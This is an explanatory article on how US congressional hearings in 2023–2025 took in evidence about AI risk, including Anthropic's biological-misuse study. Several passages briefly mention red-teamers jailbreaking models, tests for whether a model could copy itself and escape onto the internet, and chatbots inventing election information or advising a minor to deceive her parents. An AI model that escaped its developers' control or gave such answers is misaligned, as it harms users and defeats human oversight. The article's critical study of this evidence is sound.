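# Evidence cited by witnesses in US congressional hearings on AI risk, 2023 to 2025

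## How a congressional hearing takes in evidence

Between 2023 and 2025, committees of the United States Congress asked witnesses how dangerous artificial intelligence might become. Much of the testimony concerned familiar harms such as fraud, bias and lost jobs, but some concerned AI systems that could cause catastrophe by helping people build biological weapons or attack computer networks, or by escaping human control. The witnesses included heads of AI companies, people who had left those companies, professors of computer science and policy analysts. They cited research papers, company tests, demonstrations and figures about China, and members of Congress used some of these claims in letters and bills.

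A hearing is a formal session in which a committee of the House or Senate takes statements from witnesses and questions them. Carr (2006), in *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, described hearings as the main formal way for committees to gather and study information while a policy is still taking shape. Some hearings investigate wrongdoing, while others prepare the ground for legislation. The hearings with the most bearing on catastrophic AI risk include:

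- 16 May 2023: the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, with Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, among the witnesses.
- 22 June 2023: the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, with the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable AI models.
- 25 July 2023: the same Senate Judiciary subcommittee, with the head of the AI company Anthropic and two leading academics.
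- 17 September 2024: the same subcommittee again, with former staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta and a former OpenAI board member.
- 8 May 2025: the Senate Commerce Committee, on competition with China, with Altman and other technology executives.
- 25 June 2025: the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, with a co-founder of Anthropic.
- 17 December 2025: two subcommittees of the House Homeland Security Committee, on AI and cybersecurity, with a researcher from Anthropic.

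Senators also held closed meetings called the AI Insight Forums in late 2023. Participants filed statements there too, but the forums were not hearings, so hearing procedures did not apply.

### One statement, from invitation to print

The hearing of 25 July 2023 is a good example because its official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), covers all of it. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude; Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI; and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

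Witnesses testify only by invitation. Committee staff look for candidates and often interview them first, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide to arranging witnesses from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. The majority party holds the chair and therefore controls the invitations. Senate rules let the minority call its own witnesses on at least one day if most of its committee members ask, but they seldom invoke this right formally because the two parties usually agree on the witness list. The House has a similar rule. Neither chamber requires a committee to invite witnesses with opposing views.

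The choice of witnesses affects how much a panel can correct itself. Committees often seat witnesses together so that one can answer another. On 25 July all three wanted stronger oversight of AI, and none argued that the danger was exaggerated. During a discussion of openly released models, Russell told the senators that he agreed with everything the other two had said. Agreement among three experts is worth something, but here it resulted in large part from who had been invited.

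Each witness then files written testimony, a prepared statement, with the committee. The *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* sets the deadline at one day before the appearance, unless the chair and the senior minority member find good cause to waive it. Many committees ask for the text two or three days ahead. Staff may summarize it and draft questions from it, so a claim can circulate before the witness speaks. Blumenthal had read the statements, and he said in his opening speech, before any witness had spoken or taken the oath, that some of them expected the most severe biological dangers within two years.

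Witnesses deliver only a short version of their testimony aloud. In the printed volume, Amodei's prepared statement takes up about six pages, Bengio's fourteen and Russell's twenty-one, while the opening remarks of each fill a page or two. Amodei said that his written statement covered short-term, medium-term and long-term risks, and that he would spend his few minutes on the medium-term ones. He chiefly warned about biological misuse, based on an unpublished Anthropic study. Anyone who watched only the video heard about that one category and little of the reasoning around it. The written statement is therefore usually the better guide to what a witness was prepared to defend.

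Members then question the witnesses in timed rounds. Senate rules let each committee set the time limit, and several have chosen five minutes. In the House, every committee member has a right to five minutes with each witness. At the 25 July hearing, Blumenthal set seven minutes per senator. Five of the subcommittee's eleven members attended, and four asked questions. In the first round, Blumenthal asked about elections, Hawley about Google's investment in Anthropic, Amy Klobuchar about fake political videos and telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn about privacy and musicians' income. No question in that round concerned biological weapons, which Amodei had just described as a grave threat to national security. Blumenthal returned to the subject later, but nobody asked to see results.

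Members of Congress also use questions for purposes other than gathering information. *C-QUERI* (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025) collected 16,130 hearings from the two decades before the AI hearings began and trained software to predict a questioner's party from the words alone. It was right 59% of the time, eight points better than always choosing the more common party. That signal is weak overall, though accuracy passed 70% in some committees. The 25 July hearing was short of time and of people with a reason to push back, but partisanship was hardly a problem. Blumenthal closed it by praising the "bipartisan unanimity" of the panel and the senators.

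Members can put material into the record themselves. Hawley held up a *Wall Street Journal* article about workers in Kenya who had screened violent and sexual text for OpenAI, read out their pay of between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour, and asked to enter the article. Blumenthal replied "Without objection", and no further step was needed. The phrase means that no senator present objected, and it implies no judgment about the article's accuracy. The article is in the same appendix as the witnesses' prepared statements, beginning on page 81.

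After a hearing, members can send witnesses written questions, called questions for the record. Blumenthal kept the record open for two weeks so that colleagues could send them. These questions can be the most searching part of the process, because witnesses have time to look things up and members are not held to seven minutes. They can also add nothing to the printed record. Hawley had asked how large a stake Google held in Anthropic, and Amodei said he thought it was a low double-digit percentage but would need to follow up. The printed volume's table of contents lists three prepared statements and one newspaper article, but no answers to written questions and no follow-up on Google.

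The hearing record comes last. It is the published transcript with everything the committee has added to it. A Senate committee must put a transcript or recording of an open hearing online within 21 business days, and a video is enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide to witness testimony, *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Both chambers customarily print transcripts, but Hiray, Liu and colleagues (2024), who assembled more than 32,000 of them for *CoCoHD*, note that committees have no duty to publish them. Official transcripts appear on the government's publications website between two months and two years after the hearing, according to Rudra and colleagues. The volume for the 25 July 2023 hearing is dated 2024, so it was published at least five months after the hearing.

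The delay in publishing a hearing's full record matters more for AI than for most legislation, because companies may have replaced the models under discussion by the time the record appears. Until then, reporters, staff and other members of Congress work from the video, press accounts and whatever statements the witnesses or the committee posted.

### What a witness risks by being wrong

The three witnesses on 25 July took an oath, which Blumenthal called the custom of the committee. Most committees have no such custom. The Congressional Research Service reports that sworn testimony in the Senate is rare at legislative hearings and more common at investigations and confirmations. Its *House Committee Hearings* (2015) describes the same pattern in the House, though a few committees there swear in every witness by tradition. Whether an AI executive testified under oath therefore depended more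 on which committee invited them than on how serious the subject was.

Only a witness who was under oath can be charged with perjury under section 1621 of the federal criminal code. The Congressional Research Service's *Staff Depositions in Congressional Investigations* makes this point about interviews with committee staff, and it holds for hearings as well. Section 1001 applies whether or not the witness was under oath. It outlaws false statements to the federal government that are material, meaning that they could affect the matter at hand, and the Congressional Research Service (2024) lists congressional hearings among the settings it covers.

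For Congress, section 1001 covers only administrative matters and any "investigation or review" that a committee conducts under its rules. A defense lawyer might argue that a general discussion of AI policy is neither. Still, an unsworn witness who lies to a committee takes a real legal risk. The sworn testimony on AI requested in 2026 would have added liability under the perjury statute to the liability that very likely existed already.

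Written testimony can lead to charges too. Jackson's *Memorandum and Order*, from a federal court case about generic drugs, describes an indictment of one man under both statutes. Prosecutors charged him with perjury for his spoken statements to a House subcommittee in September 1989, and under section 1001 for a document he had given its staff beforehand.

None of this does much about honest error. Under the Supreme Court test quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2014), perjury requires a willful intent to give false testimony on a material matter, which excludes "confusion, mistake, or faulty memory". Amodei told the senators that AI might be able to supply all the missing steps of a biological attack in two to three years. If he believed it, the statement was lawful whether or not it came true. The same goes for a professor who relies on a weak experiment or an analyst who repeats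 a wrong number about Chinese chip production, if they do so in good faith.

The statutes apply more easily to statements of fact that a witness is in a position to know, such as whether a company ran a certain test and what it found. Those are also the statements that outsiders are least able to check. A senator can look up a published paper, but to catch a false account of unpublished research, someone would have to obtain the company's files or find an employee willing to talk.

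### Who has to disclose money

The House's Truth in Testimony rule helps a committee learn who is paying a witness whose claims it cannot check. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), witnesses from outside government must attach a curriculum vitae to their written statements. They must also disclose federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, that relate to the subject of the hearing and that they or the organizations they represent received in the past 36 months. They must also say whether they are directors, officers, advisers or other fiduciaries of any organization with an interest in the subject. The committee must publish these disclosures no later than one day after the witness appears.

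That list mostly leaves out private money. The House rule does not require an analyst to disclose that their institute depends on grants from a technology company or a wealthy foundation, or a professor to report shares in an AI company. An executive must disclose that position, but everyone at the hearing already knows it. The interests at stake in AI hearings are largely commercial and philanthropic, so a rule about federal and foreign funds misses the more important ones.

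Enforcement is also weak. The watchdog group POGO notes in *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* that witnesses self-report and each committee must enforce the rules at its own hearings. It found that think tanks could interpret the requirement that a payment be "related to the subject matter of the hearing" in ways that left potential conflicts undisclosed. The form has come up in at least one criminal case. The online magazine Responsible Statecraft describes an indictment alleging that a Korea expert, who testified to the House three times between 2016 and 2022, had hidden her work for a foreign government. The magazine calls the indictment's mention of the form rare.

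The Senate has no counterpart that applies across its committees, and the Congressional Research Service guide to Senate testimony does not mention funding disclosure. Senators who want to know about a witness's funding have to ask. On 25 July, Hawley told Amodei that Google had reportedly invested $300 million for at least a tenth of Anthropic, and Amodei agreed that this sounded "broadly correct". The hearing record therefore includes the witness's largest potential conflict of interest, but the information came from newspaper reports that Hawley had read and Amodei confirmed from memory.

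### No duty to show data, and the kinds of evidence that follow

The hearing provisions of House Rule XI and Senate Rule XXVI, as the Congressional Research Service describes them, do not require witnesses to supply data, cite sources or rely on peer-reviewed work. They govern deadlines, notice, quorums, time limits and the closing of sessions. Individual committees may add conditions, but the additions that the Congressional Research Service catalogs concern logistics and conflicts of interest, not the quality of evidence. The House Natural Resources Committee, for example, asks witnesses about their lawsuits involving the federal government. A House committee is "the sole judge of the pertinence of testimony and evidence" and so decides what belongs in the record. A committee chair has no duty to decide whether an expert's method is reliable, as a federal judge must before a jury hears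 the expert's opinion.

At the 25 July hearing, Russell told the senators that about $10 billion a month was going into companies trying to build human-level AI, and gave his source as "the numbers I've seen". Bengio said that, by his calculations, good regulation could cut the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of perhaps 100. Nobody asked him how he had calculated that figure for an event that has never occurred.

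The loose rules have some merit. Congress was trying to learn about a technology that was changing by the month, and admitting only settled, reviewed findings would have excluded most of what anyone knew about the newest models. It would also have excluded forecasts, which the senators wanted most. But under these rules, a committee's record mixes evidence of very different strength without marking the differences. Readers have to sort the evidence themselves, and a few terms help.

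A preprint is a research paper posted publicly, often before any journal or conference has reviewed it. Much AI research circulates this way. Anyone can read a preprint and try to repeat the work, but when a witness cites one that is a few weeks old, probably nobody has tried to repeat it yet.

A system card, or model card, is a developer's own report on what a model can do, what risks it carries and how the company tested it, usually published when the model comes out. On 25 July, Blumenthal cited Claude's system card as a sign that Anthropic itself worried about systems getting out of control. The testing described in these documents includes red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behavior out of a model to find its weaknesses. A system card commits the company to a public account that others can compare with the model's behavior, but the company chooses the tests and decides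 how much of the results to publish.

Outsiders have even less to check when the evidence is an internal finding. The company reports a result from its own research but publishes neither the data nor the method. Such a finding may be sound, and companies sometimes have a good reason to withhold the details, since a full account of how a model helps with a biological weapon could itself help someone make one. The committee must then rely on the witness's word, the law against false statements, and its members' questions.

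The last term, uplift, means how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than with the tools they already had, such as a search engine. Many of these documents try to measure uplift, which requires a control group of people who attempt the same task without the model. A model's correct answers to dangerous questions do not alone establish uplift, because the control group might have found the same answers in a library.

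## Spring 2023: the first hearings and the use of AI output as an exhibit

On 8 March 2023 Jason Matheny told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that AI might help people design biological weapons. Matheny was chief executive of RAND, a nonprofit that runs four research centers for the federal government, and had earlier worked on technology and national security at the White House. The two other witnesses spoke mainly about bias and error in automated decisions. The committee published the hearing as *Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

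### Matheny's two sentences on biology

Matheny's written testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), discusses biological weapons in two sentences. In the first, he listed them with new cyber weapons and large-scale disinformation among the dangers for which the country was unprepared. In the second, the last of his eight recommendations, he called for more spending on biodefense because AI might help someone design pathogens "much more destructive than those found in nature".

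Neither sentence about biology has a footnote, so a senator's staff had no source to check. For other claims, Matheny cited a Stanford ranking on the American lead in AI, a translated government plan on China's ambition to overtake the United States by 2030, and a 2020 RAND study on Chinese and Russian work on military AI.

When Gary Peters, the Democratic chair, asked what AI could do in the hands of the Chinese government, Matheny pointed to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He said such tools held great promise for medicine but could also help a state develop new pathogens. Peters then asked about biotoxins and chemical weapons. Matheny replied that China had invested in biological weapons in the past and had shown interest in ones aimed at particular ethnic groups. He also said that "a variety of research efforts" had established that the most virulent or transmissible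 pathogens are artificial. He named none of these efforts, and Peters moved on to ask another witness about the privacy of face scans.

AlphaFold is good evidence that AI can solve a hard problem in biochemistry, but much weaker evidence about weapons. An attacker would still have to choose a pathogen, make it, test it and spread it, and knowing the shape of a protein helps with only a small part of that. The committee had only Matheny's judgment to go on. He may have had better grounds than he gave, since he had directed the research agency that serves the US intelligence community and some of what he knew may have been secret.

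Matheny's warning also differed from the one that dominated later hearings. He was talking mostly about governments with scientists and laboratories using AI to speed up research they could already do. Anthropic's chief executive, who testified that July, was worried about chatbots giving people without scientific training the knowledge they lacked. Evidence for one of these dangers does not easily support the other.

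Matheny was more specific about cyberattacks. Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, asked how AI affected the security of power grids and hospitals. He said that programmers were already using language models to write a growing share of new software, and that the same tools could give many more people offensive capabilities that only states then had. He said he did not know whether defenders would keep up. He also told Richard Blumenthal that the potential for misuse was a reason for special caution about "open sourcing large language models". Blumenthal, who had been asking about children's safety online, replied that open sourcing was one way to get more transparency. He seems to have missed that Matheny was warning about open sourcing.

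No Republican was there to question Matheny. Ron Johnson, standing in as the senior Republican, had wanted the psychologist Jordan Peterson to testify by video. Peters replied that all witnesses had to appear in person after an interview with committee staff, and that Peterson's name had arrived at 8 p.m. on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing. Johnson entered Peterson's statement into the record, read parts of it aloud and announced that his party would not attend.

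He read one passage in which Peterson equated ChatGPT's score of 1020 on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, with an IQ of about 110, which would make the program more intelligent than 75% of people. The calculation, which Peterson was not present to defend, assumes that an exam score means the same thing for a language model as for a teenager.

Matheny returned to the subject on 19 April, when he told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that new cyber weapons and bioweapons without reliable defenses kept him up at night (Matheny, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). He came back to it on 22 June before the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Alstott, a RAND colleague, later wrote in a footnote that his own statement built on what Matheny, RAND's president, had told Congress. His example was one of the later 2023 statements, not the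 one from March. The footnote helps a reader trace the argument through RAND, but it leads to more testimony rather than to an experiment.

### The witnesses of 16 May

Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee held its first AI hearing on 16 May 2023. Thirteen senators attended, compared with five in July. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor known for criticizing current AI methods; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Some senators had already heard Altman in private, and Fortune (2023) reported that he had dined with dozens of lawmakers the night before.

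The most alarming words of the day came when Blumenthal quoted Altman as having once called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, since that was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. According to the rush transcript by Hendrix, *Transcript* (2023), Altman answered at length about employment. Marcus then pointed out that jobs were not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had not told the senators what was. Altman replied that he feared the industry would do significant harm to the world and that this could happen in many ways, but he did not describe any.

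Marcus, who sat beside Altman, later said he could see that Altman was sincere about these fears in a way that did not come across on television. Blumenthal, who had talked with Altman privately, agreed that he cared "deeply and intensely". These remarks are evidence that Altman was worried, but they do not show that his fears were justified.

Altman's strongest evidence was his company's testing. He said OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4, its newest model, before releasing it, with help from outside experts. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the witnesses to assume, among other things, that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, and to name two or three rules they would impose. Altman proposed a licensing agency, independent audits and tests for dangerous capabilities that a model would have to pass before release, such as whether it could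 copy itself and escape onto the internet. He offered to send a longer list, and Kennedy accepted.

Biology came up only in passing. Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, asked which capabilities should bring a model under a licensing law. Altman first asked to answer later in writing, then suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create "novel biological agents". He did not say whether GPT-4 was close to the second threshold. Ossoff then asked whether police might one day seek search warrants based on an AI prediction.

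The written questions drew more detail. Kennedy asked for OpenAI's list of dangerous-capability evaluations, and Altman (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, replied on 22 June by enclosing the GPT-4 system card for the Senate record. He directed Kennedy to a list of safety challenges on page 4, an account of the evaluations up to page 20 and the company's countermeasures after that. The Senate Judiciary Committee's published volume includes an attachment of about 60 pages among his answers, presumably this document. The Senate therefore had a description of the tests that outsiders could read and criticize, which it never got for Anthropic's biology study in July. Altman's own example from the card was fairly reassuring. In preliminary experiments, the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, had found early versions of GPT-4 ineffective at replicating themselves.

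Kennedy also asked which specific tests a model had to pass before OpenAI would release it. Altman did not list any. He wrote that a safety board reviewed the most novel models, and that OpenAI sometimes set numerical targets, such as refusing a certain percentage of outputs in a risk category, but he gave no percentages. At other times, he wrote, the company judged whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a reasonably stable point. His answer does not contradict his May testimony, in which he was telling Kennedy what the law should require. But anyone who heard him call for "specific tests that a model has to pass" could easily have assumed that OpenAI already had a fixed set of them.

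Marcus relied mostly on incidents from the press. A chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. Another seemed to have played a part in a suicide. A third had advised someone posing as a 13-year-old girl on lying to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. These incidents made a reasonable case that companies were releasing unreliable products to millions of people, but they had little to do with catastrophe, and Marcus did not claim they did. The closest he came to that subject was saying that he was frightened by Auto-GPT, free software that let a language model write code and use the internet with more autonomy. He described potential security risks but reported no attack. He said that AI that substantially improved itself might arrive in two years or in twenty. Late in the hearing he said that "we've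 hardly talked at all about long-term risk", and that he did not think the technology had reached that point.

Montgomery cited no study or incident of severe harm. She described IBM's ethics board and internal rules, and argued that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, spent much of his time asking why IBM saw no need for a new agency or a general licensing requirement.

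The senators also had non-public evidence about serious risks. Blumenthal, who sat on the Armed Services Committee, said classified briefings on AI and national security "have abounded", but that the subcommittee would not take up the subject that day.

### The senator's cloned voice

Blumenthal had opened the hearing by playing an AI-generated recording of a voice that sounded like his. The voice warned about technology outpacing regulation, the misuse of personal data, disinformation and inequality, and ended with the words "This is not the future we want." He then explained that voice-cloning software trained on his Senate floor speeches had produced the audio, and that ChatGPT had written the text when asked how he would open the hearing.

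The audio was good evidence for the narrow claim that, by May 2023, someone with public recordings of a politician and ordinary software could make a passable imitation of the politician's voice, and a chatbot could write suitable words for it. Listeners could hear the result themselves instead of relying on an expert's word. For a senator who had never used such tools, half a minute of audio was probably more useful than a page of description.

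The recording was weaker evidence that people would be fooled. The audience expected to hear Blumenthal speak on that subject at that moment and had no reason to be suspicious. He did not tell the hearing how many attempts the clip had taken or whether anyone had edited it. A proper test would play real and cloned recordings to people who did not know which was which and count their mistakes. It would also compare the clone with a human impressionist, as a study of uplift uses a control group, because people were impersonating politicians long before AI.

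A single clip also could not show how often people misused voice cloning or how much damage they did. Blumenthal instead asked what would have happened if the software had produced an endorsement of Ukraine's surrender or of Vladimir Putin's leadership, a prospect he called "really frightening". He had not tried this, so the demonstration did not show whether ChatGPT would have written such a speech or refused. A convincing fake of a senator has almost no bearing on whether AI could help someone make a pathogen or could escape its developers' control.

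Blumenthal also read out ChatGPT's explanation of why it had chosen those themes, which cited his record on consumer protection and civil rights, and said that "this apparent reasoning is pretty impressive". He was right to say "apparent", because a language model's explanation of its answer is more generated text and may not describe how it produced that answer. The exchange showed that ChatGPT could write a plausible account of his politics, but little about how the model works internally.

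The exhibit is much less persuasive in print. The official transcript includes a note that an AI-generated segment was heard, followed by the words. The words are bland, and anyone on Blumenthal's staff could have written them. Readers need the video to judge the imitation.

### Other exhibits, and what they did to the questioning

Three more senators brought AI output to the same hearing. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had asked ChatGPT for a tweet telling voters about long lines at a polling place in a church in Bloomington, Minnesota, and where to go instead. The tweet directed them to 1234 Elm Street, which she called "a completely fake thing". Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had asked for a song that sounded like the country singer Garth Brooks and got what she described as a different version of "Simple Man". Mazie Hirono, a Democrat, said her staff had generated a song for the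 Korean band BTS and a speech in her own style about the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, but she was not sure which program they had used.

These outputs were weak evidence because each was a single result, chosen by the person presenting it, with few details of how it was made. Klobuchar's example did expose a real fault, since a model that invents a polling address could mislead voters without anybody intending it. But the senators could not tell whether that happened once in two attempts or once in a thousand.

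The AI-generated exhibits still helped senators get answers from Altman. Klobuchar asked what OpenAI would do about false election information, and he said the company could detect someone generating tweets containing it in bulk, even if a single one was acceptable. Blackburn used an AI-generated song to ask whether he would promise not to train models on musicians' work without their consent. He said that artists deserved control and payment but avoided making the promise, and she kept interrupting him. Blumenthal's voice-clone recording was the most dramatic exhibit, but no senator asked the witnesses about voice cloning, and his own first questions were about accuracy labels and jobs.

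Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, instead cited a preprint posted about a month earlier. In it, researchers whom he placed at MIT and Google reported that language models trained on the news a group consumes could predict how that group would answer opinion surveys. Hawley said the predictions had "remarkable accuracy" and asked whether campaigns or foreign governments could use such models to steer voters. Altman called manipulation one of his areas of greatest concern.

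Hawley used the paper to ask a more general question than any of the exhibits could support. Marcus, another witness, said the danger was worse than Hawley supposed, because chatbots might change opinions directly. He cited a second preprint, on how opinionated language models influence their users, which he volunteered was "not yet peer reviewed". He then argued that nobody outside OpenAI could assess GPT-4's political influence without knowing its training data.

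Still, the senators questioned the paper no more closely than the chatbot output. Hawley's argument required both predicting a group's survey answers and using those predictions to design messages that would change individual votes. The preprint he cited covered only the prediction, and none of the witnesses pointed this out. Anyone could find that gap later by reading the paper, whereas nobody could reconstruct Hirono's speech without knowing which program had written it.

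Neither kind of evidence moved the discussion toward catastrophic risk. Near the end, Senator Josh Hawley listed the harms he had heard about, which were lost jobs, invasions of privacy, manipulation of behavior and opinions, and damage to elections. He asked, "Did I miss anything?" and went straight on to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), his office's account of the day, put election integrity and company liability in the headline.

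When the same subcommittee held a hearing on election deepfakes in April 2024, senators had a real case to discuss instead of a hypothetical one. That January, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice had told New Hampshire voters not to take part in the state's primary. The call showed that someone would use a cloned voice against voters, but not how common such fakes are or how many votes they change. The warnings about biological weapons had no comparable event to support them. The best-known demonstration on that subject, which reportedly used Meta's downloadable model Llama 2, took place at a closed Senate forum, not a hearing.

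## July 2023: Anthropic's unpublished study of biological misuse

Jason Matheny had warned the Senate about biological weapons in March without naming a source. Dario Amodei gave his own warning on 25 July and cited a study that his company had run but not published, so the senators depended on his description of it. His written and spoken descriptions differ.

### The claim in writing and aloud

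The *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) contains most of the detail about the study. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had spent six months working with "world-class biosecurity experts" to study how large language models, the technology behind chatbots, might contribute to the misuse of biology. He concentrated on this danger because he expected it within two to three years. He thought more distant dangers, such as AI escaping human control, were hard to address through policy, and that dealing with nearer ones would be good practice for them.

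He wrote that some steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that is not available on Google or in textbooks. The study found that AI systems at the time could fill in some of the more difficult steps, "but incompletely and unreliably", which he called the "first, nascent signs of risk". He wrote that a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems of two to three years later suggested a substantial risk that AI would supply "all the missing pieces" unless developers added suitable guardrails. Many more people might then have the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack.

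Amodei's spoken statement, as the Senate Judiciary Committee printed it, closely follows his written forecast but applies it to models in general, leaving out the condition that they lack adequate guardrails. In the next paragraph he said that Anthropic had put safeguards on its own models, so an attentive listener could have inferred that the danger was partly avoidable.

His confidence also varied during the afternoon. When Richard Blumenthal questioned him, he said the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", a stronger claim than saying there was a substantial risk. Near the end he told Josh Hawley to aim for 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024", and said that without restraints in place by then "we're going to have a really bad time". No senator asked him for a probability, but in an interview that the Dwarkesh Podcast released in August, he said the biological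 risks were not 100% certain and "could be 50-50".

### What a senator could check

Amodei's argument had three parts: an observation about current models, a forecast about later ones, and a set of policies. Senators could check very little of the observation. Anthropic had released its Claude 2 model to the American public that month, so committee staff could have asked it about pathogens, but the public version had safeguards that the experts' version lacked. An alarming answer would also have proved little. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that people often got models to say scary things about biology that they could have found on Google, and that this made the real danger harder to see.

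He meant the know-how that a laboratory worker uses when an experiment fails and the instructions do not explain why. He said that models mostly could not supply it but sometimes could. To check that, a senator would have needed the list of steps, the models' answers and a biologist to grade them. The phrase "incompletely and unreliably" could describe a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts or one that succeeds half the time. Staff could have got some idea of which was closer by asking for figures such as how many steps the study covered and how often the model got them right.

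In his written testimony, Amodei measured the power of an AI system roughly by multiplying the number of chips used in training, their speed and the efficiency of the training methods. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, that speed was doubling every one to two years, and that efficiency was doubling every year. Together, those rates imply growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 8,000 times over the two to three years of his forecast. A staff member could have checked part of the forecast by comparing the rates with public figures, and could have noticed how wide the resulting range was.

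But these figures measure only what goes into a model, and the testimony contains no data on how quickly models improve at the hard steps in biology. Amodei said on the podcast that the trend from earlier models to current ones showed "every sign" of a real problem in two or three years. He did not mention that comparison to the senators, though it was his most direct evidence for the forecast.

He also described progress in two ways that are hard to reconcile. The testimony refers to "smooth, rapid improvement", which would justify extrapolating from past results. On the podcast, he compared the biological skills to abilities that models had seemed to acquire rather suddenly, such as arithmetic in GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. If models acquire the last missing skills suddenly, extrapolating from past results is of little use for predicting when that will happen.

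Other specialists doubted that models would go on to supply "all the missing pieces". Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University had interviewed scientists from the former American and Soviet weapons programs. She told Semafor, for *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023), that people tend to imagine new technologies developing in a straight line and to forget the difficulties of those who use them. She said that each stage of a weapons program needs different trained experts, and that a chatbot cannot replace the practical wisdom gained from laboratory work. She and Amodei agreed that unwritten knowledge was the main obstacle, but disagreed about how much of it a model could put into words. Developers' later statements fit his forecast better than her doubts. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that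 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI came to say that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons.

Amodei's policy proposals were the part of his testimony that senators could best judge. He wanted the government to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the trained models on companies' servers. He wanted new models to pass safety tests before release. He also wanted more money for research on testing, with NIST, the federal standards agency, in charge. Senators could examine NIST's budget and staff, or ask how a testing law would work, without knowing any biology.

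The testing proposal also depended least on the forecast. Not knowing whether the next model will be dangerous is a reason to test it, even if the odds are 5% rather than 50%. The supply-chain proposal required further claims about China and theft, which a study of biology could not support.

Anthropic may have stood to gain from a law requiring tests that it already ran. But Amodei also wrote that rigorous standards might lead to a "substantial slowdown in AI development" and that this might be necessary, which a company trying only to protect its sales would probably have left out.

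### What Amodei offered in place of data

In his written testimony, Amodei offered any senator a more detailed private briefing. He said Anthropic had already briefed officials in the government and private research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting". He also noted that Matheny had mentioned "some similar concerns" in March.

Amodei's citation of Matheny's testimony added no evidence. According to a footnote, that testimony "is not a research publication". Amodei did not call it research, but it was only a second warning without a source. RAND, the institute that Matheny headed, later listed Amodei's testimony in its own red-teaming study (RAND, 2024) among examples of discussion and concern about the subject. Both citations were fair as evidence that people were worried, but they were not two independent confirmations.

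The officials' concern is harder to assess because Amodei did not say how many officials there were, who they were or what Anthropic had shown them. It is also easy to alarm people in a briefing on this subject. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) described how Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a box of test tubes to a White House briefing. The box held ingredients for a potential pandemic pathogen, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe.

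This appears to be the box described in Dance's *New York Times* article *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. According to Dance, Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, prepared the 2023 demonstration with ChatGPT, so it was not part of Anthropic's study of Claude. The ingredients in the box were unassembled. Officials who saw it learned that a chatbot could give an expert accurate instructions, but not whether an untrained person would have succeeded, or done just as well with a search engine.

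The private briefing was the most useful of the three offers. A senator who accepted might have seen everything. Blumenthal mentioned at the hearing that he and Amodei had talked about how Anthropic tested its model. But few senators could judge the results without bringing their own biologist, and a private conversation leaves nothing for colleagues, critics or later readers to examine.

### Anthropic's published account

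The day after the hearing, Anthropic posted *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), which describes the method in more detail. The company had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts. If that is the total, it equals about four weeks of full-time work by one person, spread over six months. The experts first decided what information would be dangerous and how accurate a model would have to be, since doing harm usually requires a long chain of correct information. They then questioned the model through a secure interface without the usual monitoring. They also learned to "jailbreak" it, or word requests so that it gives answers it is trained to refuse.

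The post gives more specific results than the testimony. The models sometimes produced detailed, accurate knowledge at an expert level, though this was rare in most of the areas studied and frequent in others. Larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, and could make some otherwise impossible tasks possible. It described both effects as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

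Amodei did not tell the senators that the effect was probably small. He used the phrase "incompletely and unreliably" to describe the quality of the answers, and a listener could easily have thought that even unreliable answers were already a considerable help to terrorists.

The post also reported that changes in training reduced the harmful answers, and that filters made it harder to collect the long chain of information an attacker would need. Anthropic said it had built both into its public model but gave no figures for how well they worked.

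The company also listed experiments it still wanted to run, including a "very important" one to measure how much a model speeds up harmful work compared with, for example, a search engine. Without that comparison, the post's statement about the internet was the experts' judgment rather than a measurement of uplift.

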